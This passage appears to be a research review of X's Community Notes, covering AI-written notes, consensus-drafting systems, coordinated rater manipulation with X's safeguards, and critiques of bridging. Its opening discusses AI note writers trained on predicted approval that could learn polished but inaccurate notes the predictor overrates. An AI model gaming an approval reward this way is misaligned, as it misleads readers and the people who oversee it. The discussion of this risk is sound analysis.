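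Repeated over thousands of posts, this could also make notes more alike. The reward does not favour variety, so once the model finds a tone and structure that score well, training does little to push it towards others. The predictor would also become less reliable as the model's notes grew less like the human notes used to train the predictor. Training could then favour notes whose approval the predictor overestimates.

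Li and colleagues foresaw most of this. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which polished but inaccurate notes win approval, and of notes converging on a bland, inoffensive style. As a partial remedy, they suggested rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval. They also thought AI assistants could help raters, for example with one model attacking a note and another defending it.

X has since put some version of the idea into practice. Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok's training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but do not say whether its reward is a predicted intercept. The dangers that Li and colleagues described remain mostly predictions. Neither Miller's team nor Li and Bakker had experts check the accuracy of AI notes. Li and Bakker's writer had a lower rate of "Not Helpful" verdicts than humans on the same posts (1.12% against 4.13%), but a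 low rate would be expected from persuasive notes as well as accurate ones.

Independent fact-checkers could settle much of this by checking the accuracy of AI and human notes on the same posts without knowing who wrote them. If AI notes win more approval than equally accurate human notes, some of the difference is due to their style. The test would be most informative on notes whose errors are hard to spot, since raters probably reject notes with obvious errors.

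The evidence on rater overload, another of Li and colleagues' concerns, is better and so far reassuring. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of published notes. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per published note as other writers did, though early deletion accounts for some of the difference.

### Combining notes to maximise consensus

A system can also write for agreement without this kind of training, by producing many drafts and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) did this for posts that had several proposed notes but no published one. A language model combined the existing notes into 100 candidate drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million ratings, predicted how a random jury of contributors would rate each draft, and the Community Notes formula turned the predictions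 into a score. The software rejected drafts that were argumentative, speculative or too long, or that added new links, and kept the highest-scoring draft of the rest.

In a survey experiment, 42 Americans, evenly split between left and right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Supernotes had an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes, but this was still below the publication threshold of 0.40.

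The choice of posts favoured Supernotes, because De and colleagues included a post only if their model predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and score above 0.40. In a smaller follow-up, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft from the same language model 61.5% of the time. Choosing a draft by predicted consensus therefore helped, but much of the benefit probably came from having a competent summary at all.

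When De and colleagues tested the predictor on past posts, it picked the note that raters had liked best 70% of the time. The top scorer among 100 drafts may therefore be one that the predictor overrated.

One Supernote shows what a consensus version can leave out. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note said that he lacked the authority, another described his plan to keep medical debt off credit reports, and a third said bluntly that he was already president, so re-election would change nothing. The Supernote combined the first two points in neutral language and dropped the third, which was fair, if tactless, and which many readers would have found relevant.

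### Statements for a whole group

Supernotes adapted a method that researchers had developed for political statements. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express their common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statement with the most predicted support, criticised it and received a revised version.

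The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of non-professional human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the process. An online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

The critique round was meant to keep the system from just writing down the majority's view. The team analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenters' points while still respecting the majority. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that an AI mediator will ignore the minority. But a statement can include an objection without any concession to it. Approval also doesn't show whether the text is still specific enough to act on, since people may approve of a vague statement because each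 of them reads it differently.

X tried a similar cycle of drafting and criticism on a live platform in February 2026. In its Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the software decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May.

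Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes revised more times improved more. The software adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised sources but only 1.2% of those that expressed moral or personal judgements. This filter is mostly sensible for a fact-checking note, but in a statement of a group's political views it would remove much of what people disagree about.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached published status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Habermas Machine participants had agreed to see the process through, whereas contributors on X can leave whenever they like. The Habermas result may therefore depend on conditions that a large platform can't easily reproduce.

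### Is the writing becoming more alike?

Few studies directly measure homogenization in AI-written notes. The most useful study would compare AI and human notes on the same posts, looking at their wording, range of sources and main points. It would also track the range of subjects before and after September 2025. The evaluations by Miller's team and by Li and Bakker focus on ratings, speed and coverage, which can all improve while variety falls.

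Some indirect evidence comes from Indicator, which analysed the sources and languages of nearly 61,000 helpful notes published since AI writers arrived. It concluded that the AI writers' languages and topics reflect the bias of their algorithmic setup. Some of the sameness is deliberate, because the software behind Collaborative Notes rejects drafts that are not in English or are stylistically unusual, according to De and colleagues.

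Authorship has also become far more concentrated. In 2024 the most active 7.5% of authors wrote half of all helpful notes, according to Indicator, but they were still a large group with different interests and habits. One automated system now writes about as large a share. If it handles a language badly or can't open a certain kind of source, that weakness will affect half of the published notes. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated access, so her automated writer had to wait for journalists to repeat what election officials had already posted.

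The best measurements of sameness in AI writing come from ordinary chatbot answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, for example by comforting a grieving person with religious faith or with secular advice.

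Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and almost all of the models' English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. Drawing several answers from the same model helped little. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

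This finding concerns values, which there is less reason to express in a fact-checking note. It also doesn't show that rewarding agreement makes writing more uniform, because these were general-purpose models that hadn't been trained for bridging. But it matters for training on community feedback, because if all the drafts raters see reflect similar values, the reward model can't learn from their ratings that some raters would have preferred a different approach.

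The study also found a simple partial remedy. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once representing diverse values, at least one answer expressed traditional values 60% of the time. The models could produce the missing answers but rarely did so by default. A developer of note writers could use the same technique to give raters drafts that differ, for instance, in which claim they address first or how much background they include.

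### More notes on more posts

The clearest benefit of AI writers is volume. Miller and colleagues report that X was publishing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a human. Collaborative notes also reach neglected posts, since 76.5% of posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

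Some of those posts might have received a human note if the AI had not written one first. Miller and colleagues infer from the absence of a human note that contributors were satisfied with the AI's version, but contributors may also have stopped looking. Purnell found no sign of displacement up to March 2026, as people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. The later figures are less clear, but if the Community Writer's share of published notes was still 52% in September, everyone else's output was at most 89% of the total a year earlier (48% of 1.86), so human writers would have been publishing at least 11% fewer notes.

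Even a real decline would not prove that AI caused it. Indicator reported in 2025 that the number of active writers had mostly fallen that year. Of the people who started writing in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% for the second half of 2024. Losing human writers would matter most for breaking news and local events, where Li and colleagues expect people to know things that a model can't find. In June, 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

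The evidence on speed is mixed but improving. In Purnell's data, AI and human notes took about the same time to reach a verdict after submission, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. By June 2026, the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where someone else also wrote one, not counting notes it later deleted. Access to the largest feed helps because posts typically appear there about three hours after publication, compared with ten hours for the smallest.

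AI writers have helped less on the subjects where raters disagree most. DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed it, fact-checkers quickly wrote about it, and both people and AI writers proposed notes. X published none of the notes because none won enough support from both sides.

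## Can agreement be faked or blocked?

Community Notes raters couldn't agree on a vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, even though anyone could check it. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that dozens of people wrote notes after posts falsely claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. One such post drew 4.6 million views.

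Accounts that work together can vote a note down, and a note blocked this way has the same status as one whose critics sincerely disbelieved it. They can also try to make a bad note appear to have support from both sides. Bridging makes faking support harder than an ordinary vote does, but it makes blocking easier, because a note needs some approval from each side and either side can withhold it.

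### Why a large crowd is not enough

Under a popularity rule, whoever controls the most accounts can publish what they like. In Community Notes, as calculated earlier, approval from any number of raters at +0.5 raises a note's intercept to only 0.29, well short of the required 0.40. Raters also need a verified phone number, at least six months on X and no recent rule violations.

However, X infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, and people choose which notes to rate and how. The algorithm can therefore treat accounts with different rating histories as having different viewpoints, even if one person controls them all. It treats a rater with little history as neutral, because the model's penalties pull an uncertain viewpoint factor toward zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* describes this as both a strength and a vulnerability. It stops a few early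 ratings from marking someone as a partisan, but approval from neutral raters has a lot of influence.

X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so outsiders can estimate where each account stands. This openness helps attackers, but it also made most of the research on the problem possible.

### How many ratings would fake agreement take?

Selvam and colleagues gave the most detailed answer at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. Three of the seven authors are at Stanford. The other four work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author had interned on that team. The group worked entirely on a copy of the public data, not on the live system.

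They first showed that 100 simulated accounts could end up with viewpoint factors spread from about −0.4 to 0.4. Then they estimated the fewest extra ratings needed to lift each of a set of real notes, all less than two weeks old, over the threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with an intercept below | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
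|---|---|---|
| −0.05 ("Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could pass, but this allows added raters at more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. At the positions those accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were not vulnerable, and most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold.

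Selvam and colleagues call the notes below the median "lower quality", but a low intercept can also mean that a note has few ratings. Some notes in the table may therefore have been good notes that too few people had rated. The simulation shows that a small group could decide whether such notes appear, which is worrying even when the group is right.

The test covers only the core model, without X's other safeguards, and nobody else rates the note during the attack. On the live platform, a published note attracts attention and more ratings, and a bad one may soon lose its status. However, the search for the smallest number of ratings was approximate, so some notes may need fewer than estimated.

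### Why blocking takes less effort

Blocking a note usually takes fewer ratings than promoting one, because the threshold is closer to the top of the scale. If viewpoint is ignored, a "Helpful" rating from an average rater has a residual of 0.66, which is 0.26 above the threshold of 0.40, while a "Not Helpful" rating has a residual of −0.34, which is 0.74 below it. Near the threshold, offsetting one "Not Helpful" rating therefore takes almost three "Helpful" ones.

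Suppose two notes have 50 ratings each, one with an intercept of 0.38 and the other with 0.42. The first needs five more "Helpful" ratings to reach 0.40, while two "Not Helpful" ratings would push the second below 0.40. If the second note is already public and X allows it to slip to 0.39, it takes three "Not Helpful" ratings to push it below that level.

The simulated attacks in *Needs More Ratings*, described earlier, show the same imbalance. Under the core model, one account could remove a far larger share of its targets than five accounts working together could publish of theirs.

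Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined blocking on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They simulated notes of known helpfulness and raters to judge them, then ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones.

A second test used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with an average of about 92 ratings per note, to match the uneven pattern of ratings on X. More than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished, even though every rater was honest. (The paper's discussion section gives 30–40% for the mildest conditions.) When raters differed widely in how generous they were, the unpublished share rose above 80%. Sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference from the first test, though the notes in the second also varied more in quality.

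Next, Truong and colleagues added bad raters, who judged most notes honestly but voted down those good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes.

The collapse was sudden because the system filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcomes. When bad raters were rare, the filter caught most of them. Once their share passed roughly 12%, they changed the outcomes, so their ratings no longer appeared to disagree with them.

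Bad raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all the helpful ones. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected. In other scenarios, where raters were polarized or chose notes by political side, as few as 5% bad raters could block 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

### What the breakdown figure leaves out

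The simulation picked its bad raters at random, so the 12% of raters who were bad also supplied about 12% of the ratings. On X, 12% of the roughly 1.5 million raters would be 180,000 accounts, which seems to be more than most campaigns could control. But a much smaller group could supply 12% of the ratings on a particular set of notes if its members concentrated on them.

Other assumptions make the system look weaker than it probably is. The bad raters could identify helpful notes without error, which real people can't do. Truong and colleagues also modelled only the core algorithm and the filter on raters, leaving out X's checks for accounts that rate alike, its requirement for minimum support from each side, its use of sampled ratings and its newer scorers. The 12% figure therefore doesn't show how many bad raters the full system could withstand.

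The errors that occur with only honest raters can be small. The simulation counts a note as helpful if its true score is at least 0.40, so a note with a true score of 0.41 and an estimate of 0.39 is an error. In the baseline without bad raters, the algorithm missed many good notes, but the notes it published were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

### Five accounts in a British election

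Coordinated blocking appears to have happened at least once on the live platform. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on community notes* describes five accounts that worked during the 2024 British general election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

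The evidence suggests that the accounts coordinated and did not merely share opinions. They repeatedly wrote notes saying that the same tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and they voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator could not establish who organised the effort, and neither the Conservative nor the Labour press office responded to its questions, so the case is not evidence that the party was involved.

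The effect of the five accounts is harder to determine. Notes on the targeted tweets lost their visible status more often than usual, but notes about an election are divisive, and other people were voting on them too. Indicator also acknowledges that the group did not always succeed and that its arguments were sometimes correct, so some of the notes may have deserved to lose that status.

The operation's five accounts are a negligible fraction of X's raters, but five ratings are about 9% of the 57 on a typical published note. That can be enough to push a note below the threshold if it was only just above it. The operation also fits the concern about organised disinformation networks that the Oversight Board raised with Meta.

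### A few very active raters

A small group can also have great influence without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. This concentration increased between 2021 and 2022, then stayed roughly constant.

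The study estimated raters' political leanings from 18 million ratings of notes on posts by authors with a known party. Raters who approved corrections of Democrats and rejected corrections of Republicans counted as leaning Republican, and those who did the reverse counted as leaning Democratic. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth leaned Republican on balance and split much more sharply into two camps. Raters also returned to notes about the same authors far more often than chance would predict.

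Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing just ten people caused 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) to lose their published status and another 7,768 notes to lose their "Not Helpful" status.

These results show that many decisions are fragile, but they are not evidence of manipulation. Nudo and colleagues did not test for coordination, and someone who rates thousands of notes may just care a lot about politics. The ten raters probably helped the 4,587 notes appear rather than blocking them, since the notes were public when their ratings were counted and disappeared when those ratings were removed. Some notes may also have disappeared because removing any ratings can push a note back under the volume test's threshold.

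X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation, so the company can discard the ratings or suspend the accounts involved. Sincere but very active raters have broken no rule. X can limit its reliance on them, but treating them as cheats would punish the volunteers who do most of the rating.

### X's safeguards and what they cost

X looks for groups of accounts whose ratings coincide unusually often. It may drop their ratings, or refit the model without them to see which notes' scores change substantially. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best matched to their attack, because accounts become easier to detect as they work together on more notes. This safeguard is less likely to catch a group that acts only once or twice.

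Such a check can also catch innocent people. Two Conservatives who follow the same politicians may rate the same notes the same way without ever having been in contact. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) offers one approach to this problem. Its general method first measures how far the ratings on an item depart from the expected distribution, without looking at who gave them. It then checks which accounts keep turning up where the ratings look distorted. This keeps suspicion of a particular account from influencing the first step, but sincere partisans could still distort a distribution together.

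A second safeguard recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, which would be about 1,300 people in Nudo's data. If the score falls too far, the note needs more ratings. This limits the influence of these raters without requiring evidence that they did anything wrong, but it also delays good notes that depend on their early support.

The minimum of four "Helpful" ratings from each side can cause much longer delays. Suppose an accurate note receives six ratings an hour, but only one in ten comes from the side it criticises. If 80% of those raters call it "Helpful", four such ratings take a little over eight hours to arrive. A minimum of eight would double the wait to nearly 17 hours, and by then the post has probably reached most of the people who will ever see it.

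Requiring a minimum number of ratings is a good defence against a one-sided crowd, but coordinated accounts that already appear to come from both sides can meet the requirement without waiting for other users. According to Selvam and colleagues, it adds at most a few ratings to the attack they studied. Against such accounts, the requirement delays honest notes more than dishonest ones.

### Asking a random sample

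X's newest safeguard uses ratings requested from randomly chosen contributors. X recalculates a note's score from these ratings alone and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Attackers can't choose to be in the random sample, even though they can rate any note.

Selvam and colleagues, who developed this check, estimate that manipulating one note without it takes about ten accounts and costs roughly $30, nearly all of it for phone plans. If X sampled 1% of raters, an attacker would need about a thousand accounts to get ten into the sample, which would cost about $3,000. This estimate comes from a simple cost model that leaves out X's other safeguards, and $3,000 is not much for a government or a well-funded campaign. But the accounts also have to be old enough, and it is much harder to keep a thousand of them from being detected than ten.

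Small samples, however, are unreliable. If 80% of contributors would find a note helpful, and the rule requires approval from at least four of five sampled raters, the note would fail about 26% of the time by chance alone. A larger sample would reduce these errors, but X would have to wait for more people to answer.

The recalculation without hyperactive raters, the minimum support from each side and the sampled score can all hold back a note that looks too popular, but none of them restores a note that hostile accounts have voted down. Of these safeguards, only the detection of correlated raters can restore such a note, by discarding the hostile ratings. X could in principle also use sampled ratings to restore notes that random contributors like much better than volunteers do, but it would need enough sampled ratings to be confident about each note.

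*Needs More Ratings* gives a rare measurement of how many good notes a stricter test can hold back. Its precedent rule would add 35,945 notes to those X published if each note had to still qualify after one more strongly hostile rating, and 85.8% of the sampled ratings on the added notes would be "Helpful". Without that requirement, the rule would add 139,019 notes, and the share would be 82.7%. The requirement therefore excludes about 103,000 notes while raising the share by three percentage points, and raters probably liked most of the excluded notes. Requiring notes to withstand two hostile ratings eliminated the rule's speed advantage without improving quality.

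### Giving better raters more weight

A different kind of defence tries to get more information from the ratings that X already has. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* adds one number per rater to the core model, called quality sensitivity:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

The current model in effect gives everyone a sensitivity of 1. The new model estimates each person's sensitivity from how closely their ratings follow the notes' overall quality, after removing the effects of the person's generosity and viewpoint. Someone who rates purely by party gets a low sensitivity because the viewpoint factor already explains their ratings.

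Weighting raters by consistency, the proposal discussed earlier, could give strict partisans the most influence. The paper tested that kind of weighting on real ratings and found that it did favour raters with more extreme viewpoints. Quality sensitivity, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how extreme a rater's viewpoints were.

For example, suppose ten honest raters leave residuals of 0.60 on a note and five hostile ones leave −0.34. With equal weights and no penalty, the note's score is the average, 0.29. In the new model, the score is the sum of each residual times the rater's sensitivity, divided by the sum of the squared sensitivities. If the honest raters have a sensitivity of 1 and the hostile ones 0.5, the score is 5.15 divided by 11.25, or 0.46, and the note passes. But if the hostile raters have built up good records and also have a sensitivity of 1, the score is 0.29 again.

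In tests on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current model to reach the same accuracy. If that held on the live system, it would reduce delays instead of adding to them. But the tests measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also have scored well. A separate test on artificial data with known answers is more reassuring. When 30% of raters were bad, the new method's error was about a quarter lower.

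Protection against coordinated attacks was more modest. The paper simulated groups of 10 to 80 raters with established records who voted down highly rated notes from the other side. The new method reduced the typical change in the targeted notes' scores by about 22% for groups of 40, but by only about 4% for groups of 10 (39% and 8% when measured as squared change). The method protected least against the smallest groups, which are the closest in size to the one Indicator found.

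The weighting could also penalise people for being right before others are. An expert who notices a flaw that most raters miss will seem insensitive to quality until the others notice it too. According to the paper, the expert's weight should then recover, but it may not if the flaw stays obscure.

A platform could make the method harder to exploit by starting new raters with a sensitivity near 0 instead of 1, so that they had to earn their influence. New accounts could then do little damage, but honest newcomers would also have little influence, and notes that depended on them would take longer to appear.

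## Are legitimate minority views suppressed?

Minority views can go unseen even when nobody is cheating, because most raters sincerely reject them or too few raters see them. Bridging affects different kinds of minorities differently.

Diverse approval protects the smaller political camp most because it ignores group size. In the three-post example, 20 people could block what 80 wanted, although they could not get their own favourite shown. On X, this protection may be weaker than it looks, partly because minority raters may have drifted toward the majority after 2022. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that 71.2% of notes fall on the same side of the viewpoint line as their author, so a camp with fewer note authors starts with fewer notes it likes.

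A disadvantaged social group, such as an ethnic minority, has no veto unless it matches one of the political camps. Other minorities differ from the majority over something the algorithm does not model, such as whether to trust public health agencies. Speakers of a small language may agree about a note but have too few raters to get it published.

### What would make a view legitimate?

The obvious standard for a Community Note is whether it is accurate, well sourced and relevant to the post. A minority is not entitled to attach a false correction to someone else's post, even if its members sincerely believe it.

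Accuracy is often the wrong test for opinions in a public discussion. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) draws on an ideal from research on deliberation that any view held by a significant share of the population should get some attention. This standard depends on how many people hold a view, not on whether they are right. A platform can combine it with rules against threats and harassment. The platform also doesn't have to publish the view as a correction, since people only need to be able to find it among others.

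### A divide the algorithm leaves out

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They placed each rater and note on two axes instead of the usual one, which mostly follows left-right politics.

To check that the extra axis was real, they predicted ratings held back from the fit, using a smaller, later release of X's data. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis lowered it by less than 0.001. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two axes predicted no better than none.

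They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes about immigration, the subject that most divides left from right, lie near zero. They did not measure anyone's trust directly. In a further test, they estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other subjects and used those positions to predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes. The second axis improved the predictions considerably, so it reflects a lasting difference between raters and not just the subject of a note. But the test could not confirm that the difference was trust, and part of the axis may reflect region or language.

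Andreou and Sirivianos then took the 20% of notes that least divided left and right, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by their distance from zero on the trust axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest zero and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Without the 100-rating minimum, the share fell from 45.8% to 2.7%, partly because notes that divide people on trust attract about half as many ratings.

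A bridging rule should publish few notes that divide people, so the gap does not by itself show suppression. These notes also had lower intercepts than the others whether the model had one axis or two, so a two-axis model would not publish them under X's present rule either. The study did not check accuracy, and the unpublished notes may include both sound corrections that distrustful raters reject for citing a health agency and false notes that only distrustful raters like. Having experts check a sample would help to tell these apart.

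A hypothetical note shows what a second axis would change. Everyone who trusts institutions approves of the note, everyone who distrusts them rejects it, and both groups are half left-wing and half right-wing. If we ignore the penalties and use the same allowance of 0.34 for general generosity, the note's score depends on how many raters trust institutions and how many distrust them.

| Raters who trust institutions | Score with the left-right axis only | Score with both axes |
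|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20% | −0.14 | 0.16 |

If the model has only the left-right axis, raters in effect settle the trust question by majority vote. If 80% trust institutions, the note passes the threshold of 0.40 even though the other 20% object. Adding the trust axis lets the smaller group block a note, whether that group trusts or distrusts institutions, but a note that only the smaller group likes still fails. A more detailed model would therefore help minorities block notes more than publish them. If a minority blocked a note that accurately corrected a rumour about vaccines, readers would not see the correction.

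X could publish notes that win agreement across either divide instead of requiring agreement across both. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. Left-right agreement alone would be a reasonable basis for publishing a note that experts could verify, but it would be harder to defend for a note that merely reflected a distrust shared by parts of the left and the right.

### Small language communities

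For speakers of small languages, the main problem is a shortage of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the publication rates of notes in ten languages, then estimated what each rate would be if notes in that language attracted as many ratings as notes in general. They sorted notes into six bands by number of ratings, calculated each language's publication rate within each band, and weighted the bands by their share of all notes. The table shows five of the ten languages.

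| Language | Notes | Median ratings | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |

Only Greek and Hindi notes had a lower publication rate than notes overall. After the adjustment, the rate for Greek notes was level with the rest, while the rate for Hindi notes was still lower. The study does not explain the Hindi result, which could come from the subjects of the notes, the people who rate them or the way the algorithm handles them.

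The intercept penalty probably explains part of the Greek shortfall, because it is harder on notes with few ratings. In the core model it acts like about nine ghost ratings, so a note with 19 ratings needs an average residual of about 0.59 to be published, whereas a note with 37 needs about 0.50. Greek raters therefore have to like a typical Greek note more than other raters have to like a typical note elsewhere for it to be published.

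The adjusted figures are less reliable than they look. The number of ratings is partly a result of publication, because published notes get more readers. Greek notes also did worse than notes overall in every band below 100 ratings and better above it, a difference hidden by the Greek average. Finally, the software identified languages by script and accents, so it counted many Spanish notes as Portuguese. This problem affects the Greek and Hindi figures less because those languages have distinctive scripts.

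Publication rates also don't count corrections that nobody wrote. Greek notes made up 0.08% of the total, and X had published 149 of them. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in underserved languages and suggest machine translation could let more people rate each note. They advise against a lower threshold for small languages, because a coordinated group needs fewer accounts to dominate a small pool of raters.

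### Does agreement favour the status quo?

Requiring agreement can favour existing arrangements even when each side has an equal veto. Suppose residents of one neighbourhood want the police to search them less often, and most people elsewhere are content with current practice. A bridging feed would give low scores to posts that only one of the groups agrees with. But the searches would continue, so the low scores would harm the residents more.

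Many political objections to bridging start from this kind of inequality. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that researchers treat polarization as a central threat to democracy only because they overlook differences in power. In their account, movements for equality such as the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter often increase polarization because they threaten the status of dominant groups, which then push back. They conclude that polarization may be a necessary result of efforts to achieve democracy, and that platforms should pursue equality before social cohesion.

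The argument in *A Review and Provocation*, a summary from the research centre CITAP at the University of North Carolina, applies most directly to depolarization metrics. A thermometer gap, the difference between how warmly people rate their own group and the opposing one, widens in the same way whether a minority grows angry about mistreatment or the majority grows angry about the complaint. The summary gives the example of white supremacists and racial justice activists, who count as equivalent poles in a measure of distance.

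Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarization becomes dangerous when opponents deny each other's legitimacy or lose faith in fair elections. They argue from history and earlier research, and do not test any ranking system. Polarization often accompanies struggles for equality, but that doesn't mean more hostility helps those struggles succeed.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends conflict more generally. She argues that democracy needs real contests between opponents who accept each other's right to compete, and that every consensus leaves somebody out. A platform that accepted this argument would check whose position was left out each time its system identified common ground. It could still object to dehumanising language, since Mouffe wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies.

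Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, raised a similar concern about an early version of Ovadya's proposal. He warned that a system optimized too hard for bridging could soften debate and silence some views, and asked whether climate campaigners should have to tone down troubling news. This objection is stronger than the objection that controversial topics are demoted in general, because toned-down news may also be less accurate.

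Bridging scores put new movements at a particular disadvantage because they reflect existing approval. According to Kreiss and McGregor, activists organised much of Black Lives Matter on platforms such as Twitter and Facebook. A campaign that begins with little support outside its own group has to reach other people before it can persuade them. If a feed required those people's approval before showing them the campaign's posts, it could prevent the exposure that might have won them over.

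Automated tone scores can also disadvantage some groups. Revel and colleagues cite research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments written in African American English and comments describing encounters with racism. A platform that used such a classifier in place of cross-group approval could demote an account of discrimination before anyone rated it.

Accurate notes may also ignore what harms a disadvantaged group. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025), in *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, studied published notes on tweets that contributors had labelled as satire. The contributors mostly checked whether a tweet was literally true and did not address racial or gender stereotypes in it. One note, for example, corrected a running joke that Twitter had changed the colour of its like button. Contributors could record how much harm a tweet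 might do until X removed that option in 2024.

Jude and Matamoros-Fernández give no figures for how often this happens, and they say critics have long made the same complaint about fact-checking in general. The narrow focus may therefore come more from the task X gives contributors than from bridging. Bridging probably reinforces it, though, since people who disagree about whether a joke is racist can still agree that its screenshot is fake.

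### Friendly contact and collective action

If people in a disadvantaged group come to like the advantaged group more, they may also become less inclined to challenge it. Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested this idea in two studies in *The Irony of Harmony*. In the first, they assigned participants to a high-power group, which controlled the division of course credits, or a low-power group (Association for Psychological Science, *The Irony of Harmony*). They had the two groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed.

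Members of the low-power group expected fairer treatment from the high-power group after talking about what they had in common than after talking about their differences. But after the talks about what they had in common, the high-power group treated them less fairly than they had expected.

The second study surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who reported more positive contact with Jews saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. The survey cannot show that contact caused the lower support, because people who already cared less about social change may have found it easier to make Jewish friends.

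Later research found similar patterns elsewhere. *National Identification Counteracts the Sedative Effect of Positive Intergroup Contact* describes South African studies in which Black people who had more positive contact with white people were less supportive of policies for racial equality. In a study of American college students, African Americans and Latinos with white friends gradually became less supportive of ethnic activism.

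However, the average effect is small. Reimer and Sengupta's *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* combined 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. More contact was associated with slightly less perceived injustice (a correlation of −0.07), less collective action (−0.06) and less support for policies to repair inequality (−0.07). The last correlation is roughly what would appear if 46.5% of people with above-average contact strongly supported such policies, compared with 53.5% of those with below-average contact. Depending on the outcome, 25% to 36% of the studies found a link in the opposite direction.

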